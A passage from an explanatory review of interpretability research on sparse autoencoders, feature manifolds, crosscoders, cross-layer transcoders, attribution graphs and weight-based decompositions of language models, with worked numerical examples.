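where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on it when it has nᵢ latents. An ordinary feature needs only one latent, so N latents find the N most common features. A manifold can keep using more, because each extra latent covers a smaller patch more accurately.

Suppose a manifold occurs on one token in ten. An extra latent that lowers the loss on those tokens by only 0.00002 reduces the average loss per token by 0.000002. A latent for a new feature that occurs once in a million tokens reduces it by at most 0.000001, so training assigns the latent to the manifold.

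Michaud's team assumed that the frequencies fall as i^−(1+α) and the loss on each feature as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, the number grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only about five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

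The model could also explain why an error appears to level off. When β is smaller than α, the total loss falls only as N^−β, so at β = 0.05 a dictionary ten times larger lowers it by about 11%. Over the range of sizes researchers can train, that curve would be hard to distinguish from one that levels off above zero.

The researchers say it is an open question whether real SAEs are in this regime. When they trained SAEs on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs learned axes instead of patches, and the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. Features in real networks vary in strength, so this is probably the more realistic case, and Michaud's team regard it as the best argument against their own worry. If thousands of latents covered one manifold, many of them would also point in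 nearly the same direction, but few latents in SAEs on Gemma 2 2B had such close neighbours. In one SAE, the closest neighbours were dead latents, and many of the live ones responded to single digits and letters. The team wondered whether an SAE had started to cover a manifold there and then stopped.

### Seven spokes

The weekday circle is the standard example of a manifold, but it has since become less convincing. Seven points can form a ring whether or not the arcs between them mean anything. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the arcs in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days at an early layer, moved the model's activation around it in equal steps, and measured the response at a late layer.

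The model's response came in jumps, barely changing near each weekday and changing quickly in between. The insensitive regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring at each weekday, like spokes. Discrete weekday words in the output might have caused the jumps, so the team repeated the measurement with those words blocked. The pattern weakened but did not disappear.

Gupta's team also looked for anything that might occupy the arcs between neighbouring days. Time of day was the obvious candidate, since Engels and Michaud's team had reported that an early hour shifts a day towards the one before it and a late hour towards the one after. Gupta's team found the same shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation with clock time lay outside the plane of the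 ring. Moving the activation halfway to the next day hardly changed the model's predicted hour, whereas moving it along the separate time direction changed the prediction by one to two hours. Neither uncertainty between two days nor weekdays in ordinary web text filled the arcs.

A spoke is a fixed direction with a varying strength, which is what an SAE latent represents. Seven latents could therefore describe the weekdays, even though their directions share a plane and the model can use their order for arithmetic. So the weekdays, the best-known manifold, are a poor candidate for the part that SAEs leave out. Numbers, places and degrees of belief may well be more continuous than weekdays, but Gupta's results show that a smooth curve through averages isn't enough to establish that they are.

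### Probes for harmful intent

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Detectors built on SAE latents did worse than linear probes on the model's ordinary activations when tested on kinds of prompt that had not appeared in training. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority for the time being.

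Probes learn from labelled examples and SAEs don't, which accounts for some of the gap. However, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on the project, reports that linear probes trained with labels on the SAE's reconstructions still did significantly worse on the new kinds of prompt than probes trained on the original activations. The reconstructions must therefore have lost information about harmful intent. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap.

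*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion on other tasks. Simple methods without SAEs spotted misleading correlations and poor-quality data as well as SAEs did. The researchers added that SAEs might be useful elsewhere. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warned that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

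These results disappointed many researchers, but they are weak evidence against directions as basic units. A linear probe uses a single direction, so if it detects harmful intent in x but not in x̂, the SAE's dictionary has failed to capture something that a single direction could represent. The gain from chat data suggests that training on the wrong mix of text was part of the cause.

### Explanations that keep the unit

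The simplest explanation for the remaining error is that dictionaries are still too small. This would explain why the linear part of the error shrinks as SAEs widen. It doesn't easily explain why the nonlinear part stayed the same over several orders of magnitude of dictionary size, unless the missing features are so rare that even the largest public SAEs have found very few of them.

Another possibility is that the dictionary has the right directions but the encoder, a single matrix and a threshold, chooses badly among them. To test this, Engels, Smith and Tegmark kept each SAE's directions and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search for the best combination on each input. The total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, and its nonlinear part hardly changed. The directions had been trained with the original, weaker encoder, so using a better encoder from the start might still produce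 better directions. But Bricken's team had avoided stronger encoders because they worried about finding features that the network itself can't use.

Dense features are a third possibility. If an SAE leaves out part of a dense subspace, a linear map can predict the missing part from x. Like Sun's team, Engels and his co-authors suggest giving SAEs a small channel that need not be sparse. This would relax the sparsity assumption but still treat features as linear directions, or at least linear subspaces.

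Some of the error, probably including most of the linear part, is therefore compatible with directions as the basic unit. Only the nonlinear part might require another unit, and the evidence that manifolds cause it is indirect. None of these studies removed a known manifold from a language model's activations, as Sun and colleagues removed the dense subspace, and showed that the nonlinear error fell.

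Researchers first noticed the error when they measured trained models, and Gao's team found the floor by fitting curves, without having predicted it. The idea of manifolds came from other findings. Researchers had found circles in small networks trained on modular arithmetic by 2022, and Bricken's team speculated about manifolds in 2023 because of the way latents split. Engels and Michaud's team then looked for circles in language models before anyone had analysed the error in detail. Michaud's scaling model connected the two lines of work in 2025, but it is a theory supported by toy data, and most researchers still treat directions as the basic units.

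## 2024–2026: features spread across layers

From 2022 to early 2024, researchers trained most SAEs on the activations of a single layer. They were assuming that each layer can be decomposed separately, though few people said so. If so, an SAE on layer 5 would find the features of layer 5, and researchers could explain a network by working out how the features of each layer lead to those of the next.

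### Thirteen latents for three features

A feature that layer 3 writes into the residual stream is still there at layer 10 unless something removes it, so SAEs trained on layers 3 to 10 would each use a latent for it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this duplication with a hypothetical circuit. Two features are present throughout five successive layers, and the network combines them into a third, which appears in the middle layer and stays. One SAE per layer gives 5 × 2 + 3 = 13 latents for three features, and most of the arrows in the resulting circuit connect a latent to its copy in the next layer.

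Real circuits are enlarged in the same way. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied an 18-layer research model that completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". When they used a separate dictionary for each layer, the circuit contained a path of length seven in which every latent represented Copenhagen.

The network itself may cause some of this repetition. In many transformers, the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, and each layer normalizes the stream before reading it. If the norm doubles, a feature written once reaches the next layer at half its former strength. Layers that still use the feature have to write it again, and per-layer dictionaries then represent each rewrite as a new latent.

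Near-copies of latents in neighbouring layers are only a mild anomaly, since the residual stream makes them predictable. They are evidence against treating those latents as separate units, but not against treating directions as units.

### Layers that work side by side

The theoretical objection to per-layer dictionaries is more serious, because it implies that some features have no complete latent in any layer. Let x be the residual stream and M₁ and M₂ two successive MLP layers, leaving out attention and normalisation. After both layers, the stream is

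x + M₁(x) + M₂(x + M₁(x))

If the output of M₁ hardly affects what M₂ computes, this is close to

x + M₁(x) + M₂(x)

which is what a single layer with the neurons of both would produce. Lindsey's team describes such layers as "almost parallel branches". They should be common when a calculation takes only a few steps and the model has many more layers than that. Training then has no reason to keep all the neurons that represent a feature in the same layer, and the result is cross-layer superposition, in which neurons in several layers represent one feature jointly.

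Suppose each layer has two neurons. Feature F activates the first neuron in both layers. Feature G activates the first neuron in layer 1 and the second in layer 2, and feature H activates the second in layer 1 and the first in layer 2. In layer 1, F and G both produce (1, 0), so no SAE trained there can separate them, however large it is. In layer 2, F and H both produce (1, 0). Only the combined activations from both layers distinguish all three, as (1, 0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0).

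The argument shows that training need not confine features to single layers. Only measurements can establish whether it spreads them across layers, and how often.

### The worry before the measurement

Bricken's team had trained SAEs on MLP neurons in 2023. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained theirs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. According to a reader's online notes on the paper, *Mono Semanticity in Claude 3 Sonnet*, they did this because the stream has fewer dimensions than the MLP layer, which reduces the compute needed for training, and because using it mitigates cross-layer superposition. The second reason makes sense because the stream at that point combines what several earlier layers wrote for a feature, though it lacks anything that later layers add.

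So the team was already working around cross-layer superposition five months before Lindsey's team published its measurements. But it was poorly placed to test the idea. Templeton and colleagues concede in their abstract that their set of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether the features capture what the model computes. In July 2024, after researchers had made progress on ordinary superposition, Olah listed five remaining obstacles in Anthropic's informal updates, including cross-layer superposition.

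Before the toy model of superposition appeared, Yun and colleagues had applied dictionary learning to a 12-layer transformer, fitting a single dictionary to the residual stream at every layer and tracking where each feature appeared. Lindsey's team believes Yun's group was the first to do this without labelled features. Yun's method counts a feature as the same only if it has the same direction in every layer, which turned out to be too strict.

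### One dictionary for all layers

A sparse crosscoder is an SAE that reads from several layers and writes to all of them. If aˡ is the activation vector at layer l, the latents' activations are

f = ReLU(Σₗ Wₑˡ aˡ + bₑ)

and the reconstruction of each layer is

âˡ = W_dˡ f + b_dˡ

There is one list of latents f for the whole model, but each latent has a separate direction for every layer, the matching column of W_dˡ. Two layers therefore share a latent if it is active on the same inputs in both, even if its direction changes in between. Training minimises

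L = Σₗ ‖aˡ − âˡ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σₗ ‖W_dˡ,ᵢ‖

where W_dˡ,ᵢ is latent i's direction at layer l. The penalty multiplies a latent's activation by the summed lengths of its directions. A latent that writes to ten layers pays for each of them, so the loss is comparable with the total loss of ten separate SAEs.

Lindsey's team also considered a penalty based on the length of all the directions joined into one vector. For a latent with directions of length 1 in two layers, the joined length is √2 ≈ 1.41, while the sum of the lengths is 2. The joined version gives a better balance of error and sparsity over the whole model. The team still used the sum in all its experiments because it makes the loss comparable with that of SAEs and is better suited to finding latents that belong to particular layers, but this choice later caused problems.

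A crosscoder trained on all layers of an 18-layer model had a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents. This means that the layers share a lot of structure, which separate SAEs learn repeatedly. At large training budgets, however, the crosscoder was about half as compute-efficient, because each of its latents needs weights for every layer. The crosscoder also needed clearly fewer active latents to describe the whole model at once.

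This comparison gives little evidence about how interpretable the latents are. The team had only an informal impression that crosscoder latents are about as interpretable as SAE latents.

Most latents were strongest in one layer and faded gradually before and after it, and many had substantial strength in most layers. Their directions were much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they drifted, even where the latent stayed strong. A feature that simply remains in the residual stream should keep its direction, so something must be rewriting it. A separate experiment compared the residual stream before an MLP layer with that layer's output. Many features appeared in both but had rather different directions, which suggests that MLP layers pass some features on while rotating them.

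Cross-layer superposition would make a feature build up gradually over several layers, but Lindsey and colleagues point out that the same pattern could arise if one layer produces a feature and the next amplifies it. Removing the first layer's contribution could distinguish the two explanations. The second layer's contribution should remain intact if the layers work in parallel, but not if the second amplifies the first's output. The crosscoder results can't distinguish them because a crosscoder captures only which activations occur together.

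### Latents that seem to belong to one model

A crosscoder can also read from two models instead of two layers, which researchers call model diffing. Lindsey's team trained one with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model that Anthropic had trained further to make it. The latents fell into three clear groups, with directions of appreciable length in both models, only in the base model, or only in Sonnet. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, about half a percent of the dictionary.

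Those exclusive latents should show what the further training added or removed. Some seemed to, but most were not immediately interpretable. In a follow-up, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma and other team members found that exclusive latents tend to be more polysemantic and to fire on more tokens than shared ones.

The penalty can produce false exclusives in two ways. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to model A's activations and one of length s to model B's. If a latent contributes lengths u and v in the right directions, its loss is

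(1 − u)² + (s − v)² + λ(u + v)

The loss is lowest when v = s − λ/2, or v = 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.4 and s = 0.15, the latent has no direction in model B, even though model B has the concept. Leaving the direction out adds 0.15² ≈ 0.02 of error, less than the 0.4 · 0.15 = 0.06 penalty for fully including it.

The second way works even if the concept is equally strong in both models. One shared latent has a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ, and two exclusive latents, one for each model, have the same total penalty, λ + λ. Only the limited size of the dictionary favours sharing. If the two models use the concept on slightly different inputs, separate latents fit better, and a large enough dictionary will contain two "exclusive" latents for one shared concept. If the penalty used the joined length instead, the shared latent's penalty would be √2 λ, and training would favour it.

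The same argument applies to layers. A latent that seems to be only in layers 8 to 11 may also be weakly present in layers 7 and 12, where the penalty has removed it. Crosscoder plots can therefore make features look more local than they are, whereas one would expect a tool built to find cross-layer structure to make them look more spread out.

### Replacing the MLP layers

Crosscoders that read every layer are hard to use for tracing a calculation, because a latent that reads from layer 15 can't have caused anything in layer 3. Lindsey's team also tried crosscoders in which each latent reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. Ameisen's team built its method on a similar model, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

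An ordinary transcoder resembles an SAE but has a different target. It reads an MLP layer's input and predicts that layer's output from a few active latents. An SAE describes what is in the activations, whereas a transcoder describes a step of the calculation, and researchers can put it in the MLP layer's place. In a CLT, each latent reads the residual stream xˡ at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

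fˡ = JumpReLU(Wₑˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σₖ₌₁…ₗ W_dᵏ→ˡ fᵏ

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise returns zero. The training loss adds up the squared errors over all layers, plus a penalty

λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖W_d,ᵢˡ‖ · fᵢˡ)

where ‖W_d,ᵢˡ‖ is the joined length of all the vectors that the latent writes. The tanh shape is the one that had produced too many dense latents in Anthropic's SAEs in early 2024. Combined with JumpReLU, it did slightly better than the alternatives.

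The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with 88 active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A CLT for the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, with 235 active, and an error of 21.7%.

Replacing every MLP layer's output with the CLT's predictions, while leaving attention unchanged, gives a replacement model. Its most likely next token matched the real model's on 50% of test prompts, and separate transcoders for each layer did worse with the same total number of latents. The test excluded trivial cases by using only prompts that the real model completes correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Still, the replacement model is a rough copy on these prompts. Errors in early layers feed into later ones, which then receive activations unlike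 any the CLT saw in training.

### Attribution graphs

To study one prompt, Ameisen's team corrects the replacement model. They add the cross-layer transcoder's error at each layer and token back in as a constant, and they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the real run. The resulting local replacement model reproduces the real model's output exactly, but only because of these corrections, so the match is no evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

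Freezing makes the influence of one latent on another linear, so the team can draw these influences as a graph. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible output tokens. An edge's weight is the source's activation times a fixed connection strength. If two latents with activations 2 and 3 connect to a third with strengths 0.5 and −0.2, the edge weights are 1 and −0.6. The third latent's reading is then 0.4, and it fires if its threshold is below 0.4. Because the full graph can have millions of edges, the team keeps only the nodes and edges that matter most for the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces how much of the output the graph explains by about a fifth.

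For the prompt "36+59=", one path in Haiku's graph estimates the size of the sum and another computes its last digit. The second path includes a latent for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. When the team suppressed the latents for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. When they suppressed the latents for the final 9, it should have answered 92 by the same reasoning, but it answered 91. The graph had the right general structure but didn't predict every detail.

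Cross-layer latents shortened the circuits. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path length from input to output was 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. On another prompt, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt's tokens for the CLT, compared to 37% for per-layer transcoders. Each comparison used a single prompt, but averages over a larger set showed the same pattern.

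### What the graphs leave out

Influence that can't be traced back to the prompt starts at error nodes, which feed into latents but have no inputs and can't be interpreted. The team could usually find a mechanism despite them. But when Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Such text is unlike the CLT's training data, and the tool's failure on unusual inputs is a problem for anyone who hopes to use it on attempts to trick a model.

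A larger omission is that the graphs freeze attention patterns, so they don't show why the model attends to one token rather than another. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended there because "Sally" had followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model answers B because of latents on the B option, but not how the model determined that B was correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that the graphs are essentially useless in many such cases.

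Attention seems to have a similar anomaly. In an informal update, Anthropic reported significant evidence that attention heads represent features in superposition and that some of these representations span several layers. Olah had written in 2024 that a year earlier he would have considered attention superposition a very minor problem.

CLTs also showed the splitting described earlier. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all of them. Latents also became less general as the CLT grew. To make the graphs readable, the researchers grouped related latents into "supernodes", so the units in their published diagrams are often sets of latents that a person chose.

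### Testing whether the replacement computes as the model does

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with no reconstruction error could still compute its outputs differently from the real network. In one example using per-layer transcoders, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT replaced the chain of Copenhagen latents with latents in layer 1 that write to many layers, and the mutual reinforcement disappeared from the graph. If the real model also has this reinforcement, the CLT's shorter graph is wrong about the mechanism.

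The penalty encourages such shortcuts. Suppose layer 1 detects a feature and writes it to the stream, and layer 2 reads that output and writes the feature again. A faithful description needs two latents, each writing a vector of length 1. The CLT can instead use a single latent in layer 1 that writes both vectors, with a joined length of √2. With c and the activation set to 1, this lowers the penalty from 2 · tanh(1) ≈ 1.52 to tanh(√2) ≈ 0.89. The predictions are just as good on normal inputs. But if someone deletes the feature after layer 1, the real layer 2 will stop writing it, while the CLT's latent will still write both vectors. The penalty therefore favors describing a relay as parallel work, which the CLT's designers already suspected was happening.

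Ameisen's team ran several such tests. On 20 prompts, they compared one latent's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first latent in the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also perturbed the real model and the local replacement in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded from layer to layer, especially in the size of the change. Larger dictionaries were slightly worse, so scale alone will probably not fix this. Per-layer transcoders had similar directional accuracy, so the CLT's shorter paths did not make it clearly more faithful.

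The experiments on individual circuits are weaker evidence than they look. Because the researchers hold attention fixed and impose precomputed MLP outputs, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge between two latents. They explain that only the indirect effects further downstream test the graph. They also often had to push latents to negative values, not just to zero, to change the output noticeably, which they take as a sign that the latents capture only part of each mechanism.

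Bushnaq and colleagues, who decompose weights, object to the whole approach because a transcoder is a different kind of function from the layers it imitates, so explanations based on it are hard to relate to the parameters and nonlinearities that do the calculation. Lindsey's team had raised a related concern that each step from neurons to SAE latents to crosscoders avoids some awkward details of the network but moves further from it.

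### A change that began with an argument

In this case theory came first. Templeton's team took precautions against cross-layer superposition in May 2024, and Olah listed it as a hurdle in July. Lindsey's team reported in October that layers share structure and that features drift. Toy models do not appear to have contributed. The reasoning needed only the formula for the residual stream and the existing idea of superposition, so someone could have worked it out in 2022.

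The measurements support only part of the theory. They show convincingly that neighbouring layers repeat one another, so each layer doesn't have its own separate list of features. They don't show how many features several layers produce together, because a layer that only relays a feature would look much the same as one that amplifies it. The least expected finding, drift, came from using the new tool.

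Researchers adopted cross-layer latents largely because they made circuits short enough to read. *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (Lin, 2025) announced a joint post on circuit tracing and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode, along with open-source CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues recommend per-layer transcoders, or even plain neurons, to teams without enough compute for CLTs. They estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100, and that training one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B takes about 3,800.

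## 2025–2026: from activations to pieces of the weights

SAEs, crosscoders and transcoders all describe a network's activations. They explain the weights that produce those activations only indirectly, through a second network trained to imitate the first. In 2025, a few researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, began to divide up the weights instead. Three of them later continued the work at the interpretability company Goodfire.

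In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) cited several known anomalies of SAEs as reasons to decompose weights instead of activations. SAEs don't converge on a single set of latents, their reconstruction errors are large, and they don't explain why feature directions are arranged as they are. Even with a good list of directions, researchers would still have to work out how the weights turn one layer's directions into the next layer's.

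In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues put more emphasis on the fact that a transcoder computes with functions the network doesn't have. It is hard to learn from a transcoder which weights to edit to change a model, or how the model will behave on text unlike the text researchers studied. They also complained that researchers usually study attention one head at a time, though several heads can share a job, and that tools built for MLP layers have been difficult to apply to attention. Every layer has weights, so a single method for analyzing weights might work on all of them.

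### Mechanisms as lists of weights

All the weights of a network can be written as one long vector. A parameter component is a vector of the same length, and the components add up to the network's weight vector. Braun's team hoped that each component would match one mechanism, a part of the network that does one job. Their example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve many neurons in several layers, but the weights that store it still form one vector. Removing that vector should change the output when the input calls for the fact and make no difference otherwise.

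A vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so the team needed a rule for choosing one. They started from the principle that the shortest description is best. The components should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on each input, and each should involve few layers and few directions.

The smallest toy model of superposition shows what such a split looks like. It stores two features in one dimension with the weights W = [1, −1], and the natural components are

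[1, −1] = [1, 0] + [0, −1]

If only the first feature is active, [1, 0] gives the same output as the full matrix, so this input needs only one component. Standard methods for splitting a matrix can't produce these components, because they return at most as many parts as the matrix has independent rows, which here is one.

The team's method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on a given input. It keeps the k components with the highest estimates, runs the network on their sum alone, and trains them to reproduce the original output. Other penalties push all the components to add up to the original weights and each one to be simple.

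The researchers tested the method on toy models whose mechanisms they knew. In a model that represented 40 features in 10 dimensions, the components' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with the true ones. The components were only about 94% as long as the true vectors, which resembles the shrinkage in early SAEs. In a second model, 50 neurons computed 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), and the method found a component for each function. The output barely changed when the team removed half the components at random but kept those for the active inputs. Removing the active inputs' components too caused large errors. A third model spread the same calculation over two layers of 25 neurons. The method found components that spanned both layers without any special provision for doing so, but more of them mixed two functions than in the one-layer model.

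### Removing pieces at random

The method was too expensive for real networks, since every component is as large as the whole network. It also worked only for a narrow range of settings, and k had to be right in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced whole components with much smaller pieces. They wrote each weight matrix as

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

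where every U_c V_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix, meaning one that reads a single direction and writes a single direction. If V = (1, 0) and U = (2, 1), the activations (4, 7) give a reading of 4, and the piece writes (8, 4). A matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns has 589,824 weights, while a rank-one piece of it needs only 1,536 numbers. The number of pieces can exceed the number of rows, which leaves room for superposition. If a mechanism spans several layers or directions, researchers have to join several pieces to make one full component.

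Instead of estimating importance from gradients, they trained a small network to predict, for each input, a number g between 0 and 1 for every piece. This causal importance is 1 if the network can't do without the piece and 0 if removing it makes no difference. Training then multiplies each piece by

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays intact, and a piece with g = 0 may keep any fraction of its strength. The network with these altered weights has to match the original output. Since the predictor could pass this test by giving every piece a 1, a penalty pushes g towards zero.

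Stochastic decomposition recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier toy models and in two harder ones that the first method couldn't handle. But these were all toy models, and the researchers could group the pieces easily because they already knew the mechanisms.

### A language model in 10,000 pieces

The third method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), was the first of these methods to decompose a whole language model. In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 rank-one pieces, of which about 10,000 stayed in use. On average, 205 of these, about 2%, have an importance above zero at each token. Each matrix also has a remainder that holds whatever the pieces leave out, so the pieces and the remainder add up exactly to the original weights.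 The remainder always has an importance of zero, so the model has to work without it.

A larger, eight-layer transformer predicts the importances from the activations that enter all 24 matrices. The dimensions that the team lists imply that it has over 500 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Anyone can test its predictions by removing the supposedly unneeded pieces and looking at the output, but nobody has explained how it arrives at them.

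Random removal had seemed sufficient in toy models. On language models, the team found that it missed serious faults, because a random draw from thousands of pieces seldom produces the worst combination. VPD therefore also uses an optimiser that adjusts the numbers r, within the limits set by g, to make the output as wrong as possible. Training then has to find pieces, and predictions of their importance, that keep the output accurate despite these adjustments.

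An optimiser that could freely choose which pieces to remove for each text would be too strict a test. Suppose 100 unused pieces each add a small amount of interference to some output, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01, so that they cancel. If the optimiser removes only the negative ones, the rest add up to 0.5, although none of them is doing anything useful. To avoid penalising a decomposition for such noise, the team evaluates it with a single choice of removals for a whole batch of texts, which can't be tuned to the chance interference in one text.

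A second addition addresses polysemanticity, an old problem that reappeared in pieces of the weights. Some rank-one pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when their reading was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. The team added a penalty that grows a little faster than the number of tokens that require a piece. Leaving out constant factors, the penalty is 8 · log₂(9) ≈ 25.4 for one piece that 8 tokens require, but 2 · 4 · log₂(5) ≈ 18.6 for two pieces that 4 tokens each require, so it favors separating the jobs.

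### Why splitting should not pay

An SAE can split its latent for "the" by subject because its training never tests what would happen if the inactive latents were partly switched on. VPD does test this. Suppose the network handles "the" with a single weight of 1. A decomposition could split it into a physics piece of 1, an algebra piece of 1 and a leftover piece of −1, which add up correctly. On a physics text, only the physics piece would be marked as needed. Removing the other two together gives the correct weight, 1. But the test can also remove only the leftover piece, which gives 2, or only the algebra piece, which gives 0, so this split fails. Two pieces of 0.5 would pass, but both would be needed on every text, so the penalty on importance would double.

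The same argument rules out a decomposition that is only a lookup table, with one made-up piece for every training text. It correctly allows VPD to separate two mechanisms that the network keeps apart. How well it works in practice depends on how thoroughly the optimiser searches.

As a check, the team ran VPD with between half and four times the usual number of pieces. The number in use (active at least once in a million tokens) stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, the number of live latents grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size. In a second test, 57% of the latents in a small per-layer transcoder had more than one close match in a transcoder eight times larger. The same was true of 2.7% of pieces between the smallest and largest VPD runs.

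The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because VPD pieces from different runs aren't very similar, so few of them could have several close matches. The flat count of pieces in use is better evidence. It shows that VPD doesn't use extra capacity for narrower pieces, which is what the theory predicted.

### Accuracy and readability

The language model has a loss of 2.71 on held-out text. Removing only the remainder raises it to 2.72. Keeping only the pieces with an importance above zero raises it to 2.94, about what the model had reached after 12% of its training. By that training measure, the result is slightly better than that of Gao's SAE, which replaced only one layer of GPT-4, but the two models are too different for the comparison to mean much.

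Bushnaq's team compared VPD more closely with transcoders trained on the same model. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders are usually trained to imitate activations. VPD gives a lower loss than these transcoders for the same number of active elements, under each of three ways of counting them. Part of that advantage comes from the training objective, since VPD is trained to match the model's final output. The team therefore trained transcoders to match the output as well, and tested them both in the setting they were trained for and in a different one. The table shows how much the model's loss increases when the reconstructions replace its MLP layers.

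| Method | Tested as trained | Tested in a different setting |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders that see the model's real activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders that see activations with earlier layers' errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained and tested one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four inserted |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

With matched objectives, the best transcoders have lower loss than VPD in the setting they were trained in. They do far worse in other settings, probably because they learn to compensate for one another's errors as well as imitate the layers. The team sees VPD's higher loss as a tradeoff for staying close to the real calculation. That is reasonable, though researchers who use a transcoder in only one setting may prefer the lower loss.

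To compare readability, the team showed a language model several texts that activate a piece or latent, plus one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. VPD's pieces scored about as well as latents from ordinary transcoders and better than latents from transcoders trained on the final output, but only after the team ignored importances below 0.1. This threshold is defensible because it barely changes the loss (2.95 instead of 2.94). Readability was therefore not a reason to switch from latents to pieces.

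Transcoders trained to reconstruct activations were more consistent across random seeds than VPD, which decomposes weights. The team matched each element from one run with its most similar counterpart in another and averaged the cosine similarities. Ordinary per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 and cross-layer ones 0.61. VPD scored 0.48 for the directions its pieces write, 0.52 for those they read, and 0.28 for whole pieces. Transcoders trained on the final output did no better than VPD, so the training objective probably explains much of the gap.

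If disagreement between seeds is evidence against the claim that latents are a network's own features, it is equally evidence against the claim that VPD's pieces are the network's own mechanisms. The VPD team suggests that a range of decompositions may be equally good, and is unsure how much the disagreement matters. Leask and colleagues reached a similar position about SAEs in 2025.

### Attention that several heads share

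VPD's most distinctive results concern attention. The matrices that produce queries and keys serve all the heads in a layer, so one piece can act in several heads at once. The score that decides how much one token attends to another is a sum over pairs of pieces. Each pair contributes the product of the query piece's reading on the current token, the key piece's reading on the earlier token, and the fit between the two pieces in that head at that distance between tokens. If the readings are 2 and 3 and the fit is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

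This breakdown can show why a model attends where it does, which attribution graphs leave out. In the model's second layer (layer 1, counting from 0), one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and other heads do this less. A single pair of pieces, one needed on 96.7% of tokens and the other on 99.8%, seems to be responsible in all these heads. Removing the pair's query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown it, while removing other query pieces made no visible difference.

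The same query piece also pairs with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and together they direct several heads to the last boundary in the text. Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". Its importance is high mainly when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, and it works with two key pieces that respond to those words. The combination sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

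A rank-one piece covers all heads unless training shrinks it in some of them, so the spread of its weights across heads is only weak evidence that they share a calculation. The removal experiment is much stronger evidence, but the team examined only a few behaviours, mostly in one layer of a small model.

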